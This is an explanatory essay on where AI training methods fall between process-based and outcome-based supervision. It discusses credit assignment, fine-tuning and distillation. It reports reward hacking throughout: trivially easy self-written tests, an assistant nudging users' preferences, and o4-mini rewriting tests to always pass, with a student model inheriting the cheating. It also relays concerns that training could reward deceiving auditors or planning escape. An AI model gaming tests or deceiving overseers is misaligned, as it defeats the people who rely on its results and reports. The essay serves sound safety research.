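# Where standard AI training methods fall between process-based and outcome-based supervision

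## What process-based and outcome-based supervision mean

Process-based supervision trains an AI system with feedback on the steps it takes, judged on their own merits rather than by their results. Outcome-based supervision gives feedback on the final result, regardless of the steps that produced it. A mathematics teacher supervises the process when marking every line of a pupil's working, and the outcome when marking only the final answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun gave an early written account of the distinction in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 essay from Ought, the non-profit research organization then building the AI research assistant Elicit. They described a spectrum and expected most systems to end up somewhere between the two extremes. Other researchers have since used the terms in at least two other senses.

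### How a language model learns

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

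The simplest training method uses examples. Developers take a text, such as a person's worked solution to a problem, and adjust the model's weights to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the model has already learnt from a large body of general text. The example specifies what the model should write at every point.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need example text for the model to copy. Glenn Lockwood's notes *Reinforcement learning* describe the usual loop, in which developers give the model a question, let it generate several responses, decide which are good, and update the model to make similar responses more likely. The score a response earns is its reward. The Gureckis Lab, a psychology laboratory at New York University, calls such feedback "evaluative" in its teaching notes, meaning that it indicates whether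 past behaviour was good or bad but not what to do instead. The model finds better behaviour by trial and error, so RL can produce both novel solutions and unwanted ones.

A trajectory is the whole sequence from the prompt to the end of the task, and it is divided into steps. Papers differ on how large a step is. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022), a DeepMind study of school mathematics, defines a step as one line of written reasoning, with the last line giving the answer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training AI agents, defines a step as lasting until the model receives a reward or some response from its environment, so a single step can be an entire page of code.

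In a task of several steps, RL does not ordinarily aim at the reward of each step alone. It aims at the sum of the present reward and all later ones:

r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T

Here r_i is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Training can therefore reinforce a step that received no reward if a later step received a large one.

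The evaluator is the person, model or program whose judgement becomes the reward. A program can check a sum, but for many tasks the evaluator is a person, and people are too slow to score all the responses RL needs. Developers then train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the evaluator's score and use it in place of the evaluator during training. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common kind learns from comparisons between texts and predicts how likely a new text is to resemble the ones people preferred.

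### Why the object of the feedback matters

The distinction matters partly because of reward hacking, in which a model gets high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately produced a small example. Their model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program, and earned reward when the program passed the tests. The evaluator checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its programs scored well on those tests and badly on a better set that the researchers had kept out of training.

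Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which developers train an assistant to maximize the total satisfaction its users report over many conversations. The assistant could raise that total by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still influence people, but training would no longer encourage it to.

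Another reason is that some results arrive too late to train on, or never arrive. Ought's examples include the long-term consequences of vaccines, government policy, and AI alignment research, and it says that collecting outcome data for such tasks is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Results are plentiful for tasks such as holding a viewer's attention or persuading someone in a short conversation. Stuhlmüller and Byun feared that developers who could train only on outcomes would end up with AI that was good at persuasion and poor at forecasting.

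Outcome-based supervision still has advantages. It doesn't require anyone who understands the steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that engineers can optimize a computer chip's layout by measuring its area and power consumption, whereas judging the layout process would take detailed knowledge of chip design. Outcome-based supervision can also require far less writing. In their mathematics problems, a final answer took one to four tokens and a full worked solution took hundreds. Ought concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems that engineers had divided into meaningful parts performed worse than systems trained as a whole. *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a practitioner's notes on the field, reports an apparent shift during 2025 and 2026 from hand-crafted scores for every intermediate step to scores for the final result alone.

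### Ought's definition: how the system is built

Ought classifies systems by how they are built. Process-based systems are built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of ...", while outcome-based systems are built on "end-to-end optimization, with supervision of final ...".

End-to-end optimization means adjusting all the parts of a system together to improve one overall score. The designers may have intended a role for each part, but the training doesn't ensure that the part fills it. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. One of its three neural networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But because all three are trained jointly for reward, that network need not represent the game in a way people could interpret.

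Designers build a process-based system by breaking a long task into short sub-tasks that each make sense alone. People then demonstrate the sub-tasks or give feedback on them. In a review of the medical literature, the sub-tasks might be to clarify the question, search for candidate papers, check whether each paper reports a randomized trial and how likely it is to be biased, discard the papers that fail, and combine the rest. A reader trusts the conclusion because the procedure is sound. Engineers had the same kind of confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope because its deployment followed a plan they understood.

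Stuhlmüller and Byun apply the spectrum to an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. At the outcome end, developers train a MuZero-style network on business returns or other long-term measures, so it learns to choose whatever looks good in hindsight. At the process end, the AI imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each action thoroughly in advance. In between, the AI imitates choices that people made in advance, but when several options look about equally good, it chooses among them using a prediction of the long-term measures. Ought's website calls the source of that prediction a "black-box predictor", meaning one whose workings nobody can inspect. How far this middle version sits from the process end would depend on how often options look about equally good, because the predictor affects only those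 choices.

The example depends less on decomposition than the definition suggests, since the process-based version doesn't require anyone to split a hiring decision into parts. The two versions differ in when the action is judged. The supervisor makes a foresight judgement, scoring an action before, or without, seeing its results, whereas a hindsight judgement based on business returns has to wait for those results.

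### DeepMind's definition: where the feedback attaches

Uesato and colleagues took the terms from Ought's essay and from informal discussion, and gave them definitions that were easier to test. They define outcome-based approaches as supervising the final result, and process-based approaches as supervising each step of the reasoning, including the last step, which states the result. These definitions do not depend on how a system is built. Every model in their study was a single large network that wrote out its reasoning line by line, and the researchers varied only the feedback so that they could compare the resulting errors.

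A problem from the study shows the difference. A man named Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use in two days? A model trained only on final answers correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote the nonsensical line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplied six by two, and gave the right answer, 12. An evaluator who compares the answer with the answer key gives this solution full reward. The human annotators who supplied step feedback in the study instead looked for the first line with a major mistake, and that line and every line after it counted as incorrect.

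A footnote in the paper extends the definition beyond mathematics to any sequence of actions, where an evaluator can supervise each action or the final outcome. Many machine learning researchers now use the terms roughly this way. In *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning*, for example, a "process" reward is a score given at every intermediate step.

### A third definition: whether the reward depends on consequences

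Uesato and colleagues noted that a score attached to an intermediate step may still be a score for an outcome. The person rating the step might be judging the step itself, or might be relying on a judgement of what it led to.

Some AI safety researchers therefore use a different definition, in which the supervision of an action is process-based if the reward does not depend on the consequences of carrying the action out. In *MONA*, the blog post that accompanies the paper of the same name, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah set this condition for what they call approval. The evaluator must judge an action by how good it seems for the future, "without checking what actually happens". The evaluator may hear the agent's explanation, run a prediction market, or spend thousands of hours researching the likely effects, but may not wait to observe the actual effects. The post also rules out step scores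 that developers have "reverse-engineered from outcomes".

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step*, a 2025 machine-learning paper, proves that the advantage can serve as an optimal process reward model, meaning one that scores individual steps. The advantage of a step is the expected final reward after taking it minus the average final reward expected from the same starting point. Developers can estimate it by having the model finish the task many times from each point and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Because every step gets a score, the feedback looks process-based by DeepMind's wording, but anyone who sorts by consequences will call it outcome-based, since all the information in the score comes from final answers.

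### One case, three answers

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a case on which the three definitions disagree. It discusses a proposal that Byrnes got from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In the case, an AI brainstorms for five hours with no internet access and nobody to talk to, and no human can see what it does. At the end, it proposes sending an email. An auditor scores the proposal before anyone sends the email, and the training program uses the score to adjust only what the AI did during those five hours.

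This is process-based supervision by the test of consequences, since nothing the email does in the world can affect the reward. Karnofsky's version of the idea also counts it as process-based. Ought's definition puts it well towards the outcome end, because no one can follow the five hours of computation, which are tuned as a whole to improve one score. Byrnes thinks that limits on this sort of hidden processing may be central to Ought's version.

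Under DeepMind's definition, the answer depends on the size of a step. If the email is one action among many in a longer project, the auditor is giving feedback on an individual step. If each line of the brainstorming is a step, the email is the final result and the steps that led to it receive no feedback. Byrnes at first took the second view, writing that each proposal was the outcome of a black box and that calling the arrangement process-based was "almost a shell game". He later accepted the label for Karnofsky's limited purpose, which was to avoid rewarding an AI for manipulative or power-seeking acts that its overseers had failed to notice. An AI cut off from the world while it thinks has little opportunity for such acts, and the training signal applies only to that period.

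## Four questions that place a training method

People who disagree about whether a method is process-based often agree on every fact about the training. Four questions bring those facts out.

1. What unit gets a score? It may be a token, a line of written reasoning, a whole response, an action in the world or an entire trajectory.
2. Does the score depend on what happened after the model carried out the action?
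3. How far back does credit travel from a score to the steps that came before it?
4. What did the evaluator see: the reasoning, or only the result?

Whether a method counts as process-based or outcome-based depends mainly on whether consequences affect the score. How far back training assigns credit and what the evaluator can see then qualify that label. Even if a supervisor makes only foresight judgements, training may still push the model towards some later result if earlier steps receive credit for later scores. An evaluator who sees only a result cannot judge the steps behind it.

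### What the questions separate

The unit that gets a score can be far larger than the unit that training adjusts. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys methods of credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a trajectory were responsible for its reward. Zhang divides each trajectory into turns, each turn into segments, and each segment into tokens. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt, compares each response's reward with the group's average, and applies the difference equally to every token of that response. One score can therefore make thousands of tokens more or less likely. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If an attempt at such a task earns a below-average reward, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty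 as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates the question of how much credit each action deserves from the question of how to spread that credit over the action's tokens. A poor answer to one can undermine the other. For example, if the software averages over all tokens, two actions with equal credit can affect the model unequally because one is longer. *ProCredit* (2026) tested the choice of unit by crediting the same measure of task progress either to each turn as a whole or in shrinking portions along the turn's tokens, which added no new information. Compared with spreading credit over tokens, crediting whole turns raised task completion by 8.3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 3.6 points for one with 9 billion, but made no difference at 35 billion.

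A training method can also score only some of the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) defines a partial form of supervision that labels every kth step. When k is 1, this is almost full process supervision, and when k equals the number of steps, only the final result has a label.

Dependence on consequences is also a matter of degree. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing an approval score. At one end, evaluators predict how they would finish the task themselves and consider whether the proposed action would help. Further along, they run a simulation and look at the outcome. At the far end, they play out the whole trajectory in the real environment and repeat the calculation that ordinary RL would have made, so the score is approval in name only. A score from a simulation already counts as a hindsight judgement because it uses information about what follows the action.

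How far back credit goes is separate from what the scores measure. In a reply to a reader of their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call it "a semi-orthogonal axis", because developers can give process-based feedback and still pass rewards back to earlier steps. Their test-writing experiment isolates the effect by using identical scores for ordinary RL and MONA, their method of confining each reward to the step that earned it. Only ordinary RL produced the trivially easy tests. Developers can also adjust the distance. With the discount γ set to 0.5, a reward three steps later counts for an eighth of its value. Developers can instead impose a hard limit, so that a step gets direct credit only from the next few rewards.

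Credit sent back to an early step may not be informative. In Emadi's model, the information that a final result carries about step t of an H-step process shrinks in proportion to η^(H−t), where η, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of the difference between good and bad earlier work survives each later step. Emadi gives the example of a semiconductor line with 50 stages and 10,000 finished wafers to test. If η is 0.85, the final tests can support judgements about roughly the last 47 stages, so the line needs at least one inspection along the way. If η is 0.90, the final tests would cover 72 stages, so testing at the end is enough.

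What the evaluator sees needs its own question because steps can be recorded without being judged. Under Emadi's definition of outcome supervision, the learner observes every intermediate state and lacks only the labels that mark which steps were valid. An evaluator that reads the reasoning may also respond to it even when it was trained to predict results. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, after each line of a solution, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human judgements of the lines 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound line was easier for the model than computing the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where bad reasoning is more likely to lead to a good result.

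### An invented example: the travel assistant

Suppose a travel assistant books a flight in three steps: it searches for flights, chooses one and books it. It chooses a cheap fare from an unknown ticket reseller. The reseller issues the ticket and the trip goes well. Developers could score this trajectory in at least four ways.

- They wait until the traveller is home and give every step a 1 because the trip succeeded.
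- Before the assistant does anything, a supervisor reads its whole plan and rates it 0.7. Every step gets that score.
- The supervisor approves or disapproves of each step just before the assistant carries it out. The search gets 0.9. The choice gets 0.4, because an unknown reseller might never issue the ticket. The booking, correctly filled in, gets 0.8.
- After each step, the developers let the assistant finish the task ten times in a simulator and record the share of attempts that succeed. The shares are 0.5 after the search, 0.7 after the choice and 1.0 after the booking.

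Training compares each score with a baseline, which is roughly the average score expected. Steps that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Real schemes would each have their own baseline, but this example uses 0.6 for all of them to keep the comparison simple. It also assumes, for now, that each score affects only its own step. The table shows each score, with its distance from the baseline in brackets.

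| Scheme | Search | Choose | Book | Steps reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip success | 1 (+0.4) | 1 (+0.4) | 1 (+0.4) | All |
| Rating of the whole plan | 0.7 (+0.1) | 0.7 (+0.1) | 0.7 (+0.1) | All, weakly |
| Approval of each step | 0.9 (+0.3) | 0.4 (−0.2) | 0.8 (+0.2) | Search, book |
| Share of continuations that succeed | 0.5 (−0.1) | 0.7 (+0.1) | 1.0 (+0.4) | Choose, book |

Approval and continuation shares both score each step separately, but their scores for the search and the choice conflict. The supervisor dislikes the reseller in advance, but it scores well in the simulator because seven out of ten attempts succeed. The search loses credit in the simulator, although nothing is wrong with it, because the assistant often picks a bad flight from good results.

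*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for mathematics, between whether a step is correct and the chance of reaching the right answer from it. Sampled continuations estimate that chance, which can differ from correctness because a capable model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. The team, based at Alibaba, tested reward models on finding the first wrong step in a solution. A model trained on about 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5 out of 100, while one trained on 860,000 examples labelled from continuations scored 40.1.

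The rule for turning continuations into a score can also change which steps training reinforces. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two rules in common use. The soft rule scores a step by the share of its continuations that succeed, as in the table. The hard rule scores it 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. All three of the travel assistant's steps would get a 1 under the hard rule, the same scores they would get if the developers had waited for the trip.

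The example also shows that the number of scores doesn't determine whether a method is process-based or outcome-based. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two kinds of reward, says that they "differ in granularity", with one number for the full trajectory in an outcome reward and one for each intermediate step in a process reward. By that test, trip success and the plan rating are outcome-based, while approvals and continuation shares are process-based. But the plan rating is a foresight judgement, like the approvals, because the supervisor gave both before anything happened. Continuation shares are outcome-based, like trip success, because both depend on how things turned out.

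Ordinary RL with no discounting instead credits each step with its own score and every later one. Measured against the baseline, the approvals were +0.3 for the search, −0.2 for the choice and +0.2 for the booking. The search now gets the sum of all three, +0.3. The choice gets −0.2 plus 0.2, which is zero, so training no longer discourages it despite the supervisor's disapproval. If the supervisor had given the booking a perfect 1.0, the total for the choice would have been +0.2, and training would have reinforced the one step the supervisor disliked.

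### Why the unit comes first

Whether something comes "after the action" depends on what counts as the action. Suppose a program checks the answer on the last line of a ten-line solution to a mathematics problem. If each line is an action, the first line's score depends on the nine lines that follow, so the supervision is outcome-based. If the whole solution is one action, the answer is part of that action, and the program checks part of what it scores. The training is the same in both cases, but two people who choose different units of action will label it differently and may never notice why.

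There is no single convention for what counts as an action. In Zhang's account of RL for reasoning, the action is the next token. For agents that use tools, it is the model's full response in a turn, which can contain thousands of tokens.

The choice of unit also affects how far credit appears to travel. Farquhar and colleagues note that lengthening the step is much like lengthening the optimization horizon. If the travel assistant's search, choice and booking count as one long step, credit that stays within the step covers everything the assistant did, but if they count as three steps, the same training rule sends credit back across all three. Saying that "credit travels one step" is therefore incomplete, and possibly misleading, unless the size of the step is also given.

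Some systems need more than one set of answers because their parts are trained differently. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes a question-answering system built from separate networks that write search queries, extract relevant passages and summarize them. The system is process-based by Ought's definition if it is trained on human demonstrations or feedback for each sub-task. In Ought's mixed version, which it identifies with WebGPT, the system learns to write whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers. This makes the query-writing network outcome-based, because a query's score depends on what the later networks do with it. The other networks can remain process-based.

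### The hidden process inside a step

Byrnes's original objection, that each proposal is the outcome of a black box, threatens the whole exercise. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* illustrates it with an AI designing a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor some cars use to measure distances. The AI repeatedly thinks, prints a proposed step and carries it out. Overseers audit a random sample of the printouts and train the AI on their verdicts. The printouts show a process, but nobody sees the thinking between them. Byrnes complains that the name “process-based supervision” conflates a plan for what developers do during training with the hope that the printouts describe all the processing that matters, and that the AI hasn't spent the time between them working out how to escape.

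Cutting the work into smaller pieces doesn't remove the difficulty, because a line of reasoning, or even a single token, is still the result of the computation that produced it. Ought acknowledges that neural networks are always outcome-based "to some extent", because every layer uses whatever numbers make the whole network perform well. If any hidden computation is enough to make its product an outcome, then no neural network has ever had process-based supervision, and the term is useless for telling training methods apart.

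Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a step, which ends at a reward or a response from the environment, solves this problem. The lidar AI receives neither while it is thinking silently, so the thinking and the printout form one step, which ends with the visible printout. An outcome is then something that comes back from the world after the AI has acted, and an overseer who scores a printout before anyone acts on it hasn't seen an outcome. On this definition, the lidar project can be process-based regardless of what happened inside the network.

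This answers Byrnes only on the label. Training on the score still reinforces whatever hidden thinking produced the proposal. Byrnes expects such training to favour foresight, inventive strategies and skill at predicting the auditor, all of which would also help an AI that wanted to deceive its overseers. Farquhar and colleagues accept that confining credit to one step does not prevent reward hacking within that step. In their programming task, a model could write code that recognizes the expected test cases and returns the right output for each, without solving the problem. They advise developers to keep each step small enough for an evaluator to judge accurately, and safely smaller than a model would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. Byrnes mentions two other possible remedies: limiting how much hidden computation a step allows and developing tools for reading it. The objection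 therefore belongs mainly under the fourth question, and any honest description of the method has to say that the auditor saw the proposal but not the reasoning behind it.

The definition also has awkward edge cases. Byrnes would let the AI consult an offline copy of the internet while it thinks. Read literally, the definition ends a step each time a page comes back, because the AI can react to what it reads. A brainstorm with 40 look-ups would then contain 41 steps, and training would have to pass a score on the final proposal back through all of them. Farquhar and colleagues draw the line there because they hypothesize that a sequence that branches in response to the environment is harder to evaluate than an unbroken one of the same length. Developers can also create steps at will, since a reward ends a step. The definition therefore requires them to state their unit but lets them choose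 it. For example, a twenty-line page of reasoning is one step if it is scored only at the end, and twenty if it is scored after every line.

### Three shortcuts that fail

The obvious features of a method don't reliably show whether it is process-based or outcome-based. Uesato and colleagues compare their distinction with several older ones that look similar, and most of the counterexamples come from their own experiments.

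Supervised learning is often process-based, but it can also be outcome-based, depending on the training data. The most process-based method in Uesato and colleagues' study was supervised fine-tuning on people's worked solutions. The same algorithm can train a model on final answers alone, which supervises only the outcome. The method that the researchers rank as the most outcome-based also ends in supervised fine-tuning. They showed a model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and threw away every solution with a wrong final answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the rest with the settings they had used for the human solutions. Someone who looked only at the code for this last stage couldn't tell the two methods apart, because they differ in where the text came from. The researchers remark that the procedure for providing data "often will not be fully described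 by code". A travel company that fine-tuned its assistant on records of successful trips would also be using outcomes to choose what the assistant imitates.

Reinforcement learning can also use process-based supervision. In another of the study's methods, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next line of a solution, and a reward model picked the best. The model continued from that line until it stated an answer or reached 15 lines. The reward model had learnt from human annotators' judgements of each line. The researchers treated each line as a separate episode, so a line got no credit for the ones after it. The answers to all four questions point towards process, but the method isn't purely process-based. The researchers had only 1,560 annotated solutions, so they started this reward model from the weights of another one, which had learnt from final answers.

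Finally, a model that writes out its reasoning wasn't necessarily trained with process-based supervision. The model that solved the face-mask problem wrote out its reasoning, but only its answer counted in training. Models can also learn to do this without examples of good reasoning at each step. Zhang describes how DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, developed extended written reasoning under rewards based only on whether the answer was correct. It averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Uesato and colleagues add that written reasoning may not represent the reasoning inside the network, and that this risk is greatest where a model might have an incentive to deceive. Process-based supervision requires a person or program to judge the reasoning. Writing it out makes that easier, because people can judge sentences but not patterns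 of activations.

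## Imitating human demonstrations

Where an imitation method falls between process-based and outcome-based supervision depends on its dataset, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works the same way on human worked solutions, bare answers and a model's own correct solutions. SFT on human worked solutions is the clearest case of process-based supervision among the common training methods.

### A target for every token

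Take a problem x and a demonstration made up of the tokens y_1 to y_T. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the SFT loss as a sum over those tokens:

L = −[log π(y_1 | x) + log π(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))]

Each π(…) is the probability the model assigns to the demonstration's next token, given the problem and the demonstration so far. Training adjusts the weights to make L smaller. If the model assigns three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they add 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30 to the loss, and the least probable token produces the strongest correction.

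At every position in a demonstration, the training target is the demonstrator's next token. The model always reads the demonstrator's earlier tokens rather than its own, so a mistake it would have made on line two cannot affect what it learns on line three. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that the model therefore practises only in situations the demonstrator got into, and that its errors can compound after an early mistake when it later writes on its own.

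### Three datasets and the same loss

The four questions separate three kinds of dataset for a mathematics problem, if each line of working counts as a step.

| | Human worked solutions | Final answers only | Model solutions with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets feedback? | Every token of the working and the answer | The answer's tokens | The whole solution, which developers keep or discard |
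| Does the feedback depend on what a step led to? | No | Yes, the unwritten working counts only through its answer | Yes, every line counts only through the answer |
| How far back does credit go? | Nowhere, since each token has its own target | Through all the unwritten working | To the first token |
| What did the evaluator see? | Every written step | The answer | The answer |
| Place | Process-based | Outcome-based | Outcome-based |

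*HEAL* (2026), a paper on teaching small models to reason, splits the loss into a sum over the reasoning tokens and a sum over the answer tokens. In a worked solution, nearly all the terms come from the reasoning. Without those terms, the model has to get from the problem to the answer without writing any steps, and the loss doesn't constrain how it computes the right tokens internally. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) treats this answer-only training as the baseline for judging written reasoning.

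A short target can be a step in a process rather than an outcome. The process-based business adviser that Ought describes imitates decisions. A hiring decision may be one word long, but it is a step in running a business, and its results come later. The "12" in the face-mask problem is an outcome because it completes the task.

### Fine-tuning on correct samples as reinforcement learning

Developers build the third dataset by rejection sampling, which means drawing several solutions from the model and discarding those with wrong answers. Expert iteration alternates between finding better samples in some such way and fine-tuning on them, and STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, is the version that filters written reasoning by its final answer. Uesato and colleagues call it "Final-Answer RL". The name is apt, because the update matches one from RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for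 a wrong one:

1. RL tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y)·R(y) over all possible solutions y. Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and R(y) is its reward.
2. The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that this sum rises fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), the gradient is the average of R(y)·∇log π(y) over solutions the model writes.
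3. With N sampled solutions, the estimate is 1/N times the sum of R(y_i)·∇log π(y_i).
4. Wrong solutions have a reward of 0 and drop out. What remains is 1/N times the sum of ∇log π(y_i) over the K correct solutions.
5. SFT on those K solutions lowers their average loss. The loss of a solution is −log π(y), so the update follows 1/K times the same sum.

The RL update is therefore K/N times the SFT update, as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) shows. Suppose the model writes eight solutions, and the second, fifth and seventh are correct. Let g_i be ∇log π(y_i).

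RL: (g_2 + g_5 + g_7) / 8

SFT: (g_2 + g_5 + g_7) / 3

Both updates have the same direction, but the RL update is 3/8 as long. In plain gradient descent, multiplying the RL learning rate by 8/3 would remove the difference. If the fifth solution reaches its answer through a nonsensical line, both methods reinforce that line. Uesato and colleagues changed their procedure to keep the model from imitating such errors. When they started from a model that had never trained on human solutions, they didn't reuse samples from earlier rounds, because those contained many reasoning errors.

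The equality holds only if at least one sample is correct, because otherwise RL makes no update and SFT has no data. Both methods must add up the tokens of a solution in the same way, and RL must have no clipping, no penalty for drifting from the original model, and no baseline. GRPO breaks the last condition by subtracting the group's average reward, here 3/8. Before any rescaling, each correct solution has a weight of +5/8 and each wrong one −3/8, so training pushes the model away from the five wrong solutions, which filtered SFT never uses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that even this amounts to weighted supervised learning on examples with positive and negative labels.

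The samples must also come from the current model. This is true for the first update, but developers usually make many updates on one batch of solutions, so later updates use samples from an earlier version of the model. Kim and Barke show that when samples come from another source, training behaves as if each reward were multiplied by the source's probability of writing the solution and divided by the model's. In their example, an answer checker gives two correct responses a reward of 1 each. The source writes the first response 10% of the time and the model writes it 1% of the time, so its effective reward is 10. The source writes the second 2% of the time and the model writes it 4% of the time, so its effective reward is 0.5.

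With several problems, whether SFT points in the same direction as RL also depends on how the solutions are weighted. Suppose the model gets three of eight solutions right on one problem and one of eight on another. If developers pool the four correct solutions and weight them equally, SFT still points in the same direction as RL. If they give each problem equal weight instead, the one correct solution to the harder problem counts three times as much as each of the others. Uesato and colleagues used the first weighting when starting from a prompted model, keeping every correct solution, and the second when starting from a model already fine-tuned on human solutions, keeping one per problem.

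*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that dividing by the number of successes changes the objective from the average chance of success, which ordinary RL maximises, to approximately the average logarithm of that chance. The logarithm gives more weight to hard problems, and the approximation improves with more samples. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, get the logarithm exactly by sampling until they have a fixed number of correct answers, but they doubt that there is a rigorous case for preferring the logarithm. Neither objective measures the quality of the reasoning, so the choice between them doesn't affect where the method falls between process-based and outcome-based supervision.

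*GFT* (2026) derives ordinary SFT as a form of RL, but this gives no reason to move human worked solutions towards the outcome-based end. In the derivation, the model gets a reward of 1 only if its output matches the demonstration exactly, and each success is weighted by one over the probability of producing it. The reward therefore depends on every word of the working, and a correct answer reached by a different route gets nothing.

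### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, which is usually larger or better trained. Often the teacher writes solutions and the student trains on them with SFT. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes this as a less resource-intensive substitute for matching the teacher's full set of probabilities at every token. If nobody selects the solutions by their answers, this method falls at the same point between process-based and outcome-based supervision as imitating human solutions.

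Developers often select which demonstrations to train on. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini to arithmetic puzzles set as programming tasks, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it had sometimes cheated, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Filtering by test results alone could not catch this, and about 1.2% of the final dataset was cheating. One student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had not learnt to cheat under RL alone, but after SFT on this dataset and then RL, it cheated in 96% of its final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B went through the same training and hardly cheated.

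In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution instead of the teacher, and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to write that token at that point. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common version in which the penalty for a token is the logarithm of the student's probability minus the logarithm of the teacher's. Thinking Machines set the discount factor to zero, so a token's score doesn't depend on the tokens that come after it. In one of their examples, the correct answer depends on the fact that ice cubes melt in a frying pan, but the student treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the misguided phrases but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. An outcome-based method would have checked the final answer and penalized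 every token in the solution.

On all four questions, the method is therefore closer to process-based supervision, and Thinking Machines liken it to process reward modelling. They also call its reward "unhackable", in the sense that a low penalty always means behaviour the teacher considers likely. But the feedback depends on the teacher's judgement, and a teacher can misjudge text that it would never write. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small base model with Qwen3-4B as its teacher. By the end, 99.4% of the student's responses ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and none of the teacher's. Even before training began, the teacher had scored overlong, repetitive responses better than others.

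A small change can also let the teacher score individual tokens using information about how the attempt turned out. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has been given feedback from running the student's code.

### Does a student inherit its teacher's place?

Many teacher models learnt to reason through RL on final answers, and some of what they learnt passes to the student, so a student can benefit from outcome-based training it never underwent. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*. The model reached 79.3% on the MATH benchmark after distillation from a teacher that had been through RL, and 75.9% after direct RL. Distillation from the same teacher before its RL did worse than either.

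In the two successful runs that Cui and colleagues studied, both with RL-trained teachers, given enough attempts, the original student could solve every competition problem that the trained student could. Distillation made the student produce good solutions more often, following a preference that the teacher had learned from outcomes.

The student's own training is still process-based in one important respect, because the consequences of its tokens cannot raise their scores. It has no incentive to discover a new way of tampering with a test, though it may copy one that its teacher discovered. A stricter reader could object that the *MONA* blog post rules out step scores "reverse-engineered from outcomes". How far that rule applies depends on how much of the teacher's preference came from outcomes rather than ordinary text, which the student's training code does not show. It is sensible to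 describe both stages, for example as "process-based distillation from an outcome-trained teacher".

### Two doubts about calling imitation process-based

Demonstrations show the written steps but not the thinking behind them. A person's worked solution usually leaves out the false starts and the hunch that suggested the method. Solutions written by models can be even further from the original thinking. The traces in Countdown-Code were summaries of o4-mini's reasoning, and many closed models don't reveal their reasoning at all. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct the missing reasoning from final responses, but cautions that higher accuracy in the student model would not prove that the reconstruction matches the original.

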